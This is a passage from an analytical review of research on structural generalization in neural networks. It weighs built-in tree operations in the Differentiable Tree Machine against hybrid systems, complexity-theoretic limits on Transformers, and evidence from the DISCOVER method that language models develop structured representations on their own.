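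The best score across runs is evidence that the machine can find a solution that generalizes, but the mean is a better guide to what a user would get from a single run. Training accuracy may not show which runs generalize, because a run can fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new structures, as the DTE did on tree reversal.

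## Whether structure should be built in

Soulos and colleagues argue that to handle new combinations of familiar parts, a system must be able to rearrange the parts without altering them. Both its representations and its operations must therefore keep content separate from arrangement. Earlier tree-shaped networks often did no better than ordinary networks on out-of-distribution tests. Soulos and colleagues suggested in 2024 that these networks had structured representations but lacked operations that respect the structure. A Tree2Tree LSTM, for instance, follows the branches of a tree but mixes their contents through learned nonlinear functions. The Differentiable Tree Machine supplies the missing operations with fixed versions of car, cdr and cons. Because these are linear, gradient descent can still train the network that uses them.

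The claim about earlier tree networks is a conjecture, and comparing them with the DTM can't confirm it, because the DTM also has a memory of whole trees and takes many more steps. The experiment with learned matrices is better evidence. In that experiment, keeping content separate from arrangement was enough to handle new words, but handling new structures also required the correct rule for moving subtrees.

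The fixed operations are also not enough by themselves. When Soulos and colleagues adapted the 2023 machine to the commands in SCAN, it scored zero on every test, including the ordinary one, where the sparse machine scored 1.00. The two machines perform the same tree operations and differ mainly in how they compress trees for the agent to read.

### Hybrid and unified systems

Soulos and colleagues distinguish their machine from "hybrid" systems, in which a neural network sets the parameters of a symbolic program and the program does most of the computation. Their example, NQG, uses a network to learn a grammar that translates inputs into outputs. They argue that hybrids inherit the brittleness and poor scaling of symbolic programs. NQG scored only 0.45 on the ordinary test of a simplified version of the active-sentence task without brackets, and on FOR2LAM it ran for more than seven days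 without finishing.

Smolensky and Soulos call their machine "unified" because the same computation is both neural and symbolic. For example, multiplying by the matrix for car is an ordinary linear layer that also extracts a left subtree exactly.

The term "unified" describes the interpreter well but not the agent, which is a Transformer. In 2023, Soulos and colleagues wrote that they used black-box networks to parameterize the flow of information and the decisions, which is close to what they later criticized in hybrid systems. The machine does differ from a hybrid during training, when it blends operations and errors flow back through them. Once the weights are nearly one-hot, though, it runs a discrete program whose steps a network selects, so "unified" is a better description of its training than of the trained machine.

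The scores don't show that unified systems are generally better, either. The table gives the best of five runs for the sDTM and the Transformer, while NQG's scores come from earlier papers and were achieved with the aid of pretrained word vectors.

| Test | sDTM | NQG | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, unseen word | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCAN, template | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SCAN, length | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
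| SCAN, MCD | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GeoQuery, template | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| FOR2LAM, unseen variable name | 0.61 | did not finish | 0.03 |

Soulos and colleagues claim that the sDTM handles the widest variety of tests. This is true on SCAN, but the hybrid system has perfect scores on the length and MCD tests. A small grammar generates all of SCAN, so a system that finds the right grammar can solve every new combination. The sDTM has no comparable way to turn what it learns into a general rule.

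### What the machine learned and what its designers gave it

In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (July 2026), Zichao Wei of Saarland University objects that a high score from a system with built-in rules may reflect what its designers put into it more than what it learned. A compiler with hand-written rules can interpret sentences of any depth without any training examples, but nobody would say it had learned to generalize. For Wei, the scientific question is whether a system can learn the rules from a finite amount of data.

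Wei divides each rule of a language into a syntactic half, which determines what combines with what, and a semantic half, which computes the meaning of the result. The argument that the semantic half is hard uses two complexity classes, TC0 and NC1. TC0 contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if its gates can count. NC1 contains the problems that a circuit with simpler gates can solve if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and researchers generally assume, but have not proved, that NC1 contains more.

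The argument then runs as follows:

1. Working out whether a nested formula such as "(true and not false) or false" is true is among the hardest problems in NC1. English can nest "and", "or" and "not" in the same way, so computing the meanings of English sentences is at least as hard.
2. A Transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. One that first writes out intermediate steps can in principle compute anything, if someone sets its weights by hand.
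3. Learning is more limited. Kraus and colleagues proved in 2026 that, in their mathematical model of learning, a Transformer that writes out steps can learn to generalize to longer inputs only on problems in TC0. The theorem assumes a finite alphabet and standard ways of encoding position.
4. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a pure Transformer cannot learn to interpret sentences of every depth.

Wei's example of a system that avoids the problem is AM-Parser. Its network learns how the words of a sentence combine, and a hand-designed algebra computes the meaning. On SLOG, a harder successor to *COGS*, such systems scored 70.8 per cent and Transformers scored 40.6 per cent. Wei compares this to an exam in which one student already has half the answers, because part of the solution is built into these systems.

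The theorem does not explain those scores, however. As Wei points out, a function in TC0 can reproduce the answers to any finite test, and SLOG is finite, with recursion no deeper than 12. The Transformers' failures on SLOG must come from how they learn at modest depths, which the theorem does not cover. Wei also leaves the difficulty of the syntactic half to future work, so the claim that AM-Parser's designers supplied the harder half is unproven.

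The distinction between learned and given doesn't depend on the theorem, and it also applies to the DTM, which Wei does not discuss. The DTM's designers gave it car, cdr and cons rather than a grammar. These operations contain nothing specific to English, so the agent had to learn where "was" and "by" go in a passive sentence. But they already work at depths absent from training, and the structural test measures performance at those depths.

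Separating the two contributions requires an experiment that removes one of them, because a benchmark score combines both. The experiment with learned matrices removed the built-in operations, and most of the structural score disappeared. A comparison on SCAN tested the structure in the data. The sDTM scored 0.75 on the length test when Soulos and colleagues used a purpose-written parser to arrange the training outputs into trees. It scored 0.06 when they instead placed the output words in a row at the bottom of a uniform tree. Most of the success on longer sequences therefore depended on structure that the parser supplied.

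Building in tree operations is not a defect for someone who wants a working translator, but it makes the structural generalization scores weak evidence that a network can learn on its own how to handle deeper trees.

### Structure that nobody designed

Ordinary networks might develop the necessary structure without help. McCoy and colleagues, whose four authors include Soulos and Smolensky, looked for it in August 2026 with a method called DISCOVER. The method tries to reproduce a network's internal vector E for some input with a tensor product representation followed by a linear map:

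E ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The researchers choose which roles to try, such as "second word" or "subject". Training then finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output closest to the network's vectors. Finally, the researchers replace the original vector with the formula's output and count how often the rest of the network still gives the correct answer.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. The substitution worked at least 97 per cent of the time on average for every design and task when it used roles based on a letter's position from both ends of the list. It worked poorly when all letters shared one role, which discards their order, and this shows that the formula can fail.

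They next tested seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but examined only the vector for the period that ends a list or sentence. A separate network learned to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector. It could also reconstruct them from DISCOVER's substitutes, and did so perfectly for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet." For more complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on syntax. The structure in these vectors is closer to a numbered list than to the trees that the DTM uses. Because a separate network decoded the vectors, the test doesn't show that the language models themselves use this structure.

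The experiments on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fill that gap. The model did arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence transformation, including active to passive. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors at every layer for the parts of the input that varied. With roles specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

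They also edited the model's vectors directly. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" in its object role and added those for "polite" in a subject role. The model then usually produced the output it would give for "The polite economists stopped the tourists." Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. In one set of sentence edits, moving an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time and moving a prepositional phrase 89 per cent.

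The edits are the strongest evidence in the paper. In the replacement experiments, the researchers' own parsing rules assign the roles, so the substitute vectors might contain structure that the model had not computed. An edit keeps most of the model's vector and succeeds only if the model responds to the part that changed.

This makes it harder to argue that designers must build in structured representations. It is less relevant to the other half of Soulos and colleagues' argument, which concerns operations. DISCOVER describes the vectors but not how the network produces or transforms them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

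They also ask why networks with compositional representations so often fail at compositional generalization. They raise the possibility that a network forms such representations only for combinations in its training data. For example, it might have a well-structured vector for "hedgehog" as a subject but none for "hedgehog" as an object. If so, a built-in operation that applies to every filler in the same way would still add something that training does not reliably produce.

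McCoy and colleagues do not conclude that designers should stop building structure in. They note that structure may emerge only because people produced the training data with symbolic systems, and that language models see far more text than any child hears. They suggest that designers study the structure that emerges, then correct its flaws or help it form with less training.

One of their results seems to show what such a correction could achieve. The network that reconstructed complex sentences was right 71 per cent of the time with vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96 per cent of the time with DISCOVER's substitutes. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's structure is a noisy version of an exact one. They call this view "limitivism", meaning that networks approach symbolic systems without quite becoming them. But DISCOVER computes each substitute from the sentence itself, so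 part of the gain could come from restoring words that the model's vector had lost, rather than from cleaner structure.

### A Transformer built by hand

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) constructed a modified Transformer to show that one could perform the right operations, which is a separate question from whether training would produce them. They wrote a symbolic program as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and compiled it into the network's weights. Attention checks a rule's condition by matching the contents of different positions, and retrieves the information used to carry out the action.

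The network had to infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new material. It was shown a passive sentence with its logical form, and had to produce the logical form of another passive sentence. The symbols could also be meaningless strings, so that knowing English would not help. The network was correct on the first 1,000 examples of each of four test sets. Three of the sets were out-of-distribution, and trained networks had struggled with them. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their programming language can express any computation.

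So a Transformer doesn't need built-in tree operations to process symbols exactly, although this one used all-or-nothing attention, which standard models lack. The abstract of the 2025 journal version adds that the work concerns computability, not learnability. Perfect scores from hand-set weights show that a solution exists, but training might never find it. Smolensky and colleagues propose looking for the same mechanisms in trained models, and would count finding them as a vindication of symbolic theory.

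Smolensky's recent teaching has the same emphasis. In *Whatmough Lecture XVIII*, at Harvard in April 2025, he asked whether the fluent syntax of language models refutes basic principles of generative linguistics, including that human-level syntax requires symbolic rules and that children need innate grammatical knowledge. His answer was a "nuanced" no, and he planned to spend most of the lecture on the principle about rules. His course at a spring school in Portugal, *Symbol Processing in Transformers and Other Neural Networks* (2026), also centred on the hand-built Transformer. In this later work he is trying to explain how ordinary networks manage without the structure that the DTM was meant to add.

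### Large models without built-in trees

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) draw a less favourable conclusion for symbols in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They point out that the traditional case for symbols in the mind rested on behaviour. People combine ideas freely, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn from a few examples, and for a long time only symbolic models could do the same. Networks with no built-in symbols now do all of this. They still make mistakes, but so do people, who let what they know about the world interfere with their logic and struggle with deeply nested sentences.

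Griffiths and colleagues also explain how a network could acquire a bias that its designers did not build in. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning problems, each with its own training and test examples, and so learns how to generalize. Pretraining on varied text may have a similar effect. Griffiths and colleagues therefore warn against judging pretrained networks by the failures of networks trained from scratch.

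This is a serious problem for the DTM's evidence, although Griffiths and colleagues do not mention the DTM. The DTM experiments compare built-in structure only with networks that had no such practice. If practice can teach a network to treat a deeper noun phrase like a shallow one, fixed matrices are only one way to get that result, and a less flexible one.

Large models without built-in trees now excel at writing code and at mathematics, including research problems. Both subjects are full of nested expressions, so a network does not need hand-designed tree operations to work well with nested structure. The 40.6 per cent that Wei quotes for Transformers comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 and does not show what current models can do.

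Success in mathematics is still not a controlled test of structural generalization. Nobody withheld deep expressions from these models' training data, whereas the DTM's tests withheld particular words and structures. Current models can also write and run a program. The interpreter then evaluates an expression of any depth exactly, so Wei's limit on what a Transformer can learn to do by itself no longer applies. As in the DTM, a network makes the choices and a fixed mechanism carries them out. Unlike the DTM, the model can choose its tool and write its own loops.

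The better remaining argument for built-in structure is that it might let models learn from less data. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions, and models limited to as many words as people get are much less capable. The DTM learned its sentence tasks from 10,000 examples, but these were artificial sentences that came with parse trees. If built-in structure reduces the data needed, it should have helped on GeoQuery, a small set of human-written questions, but the sDTM scored 0.73 on the ordinary test and a Transformer trained on the same questions scored 0.88.
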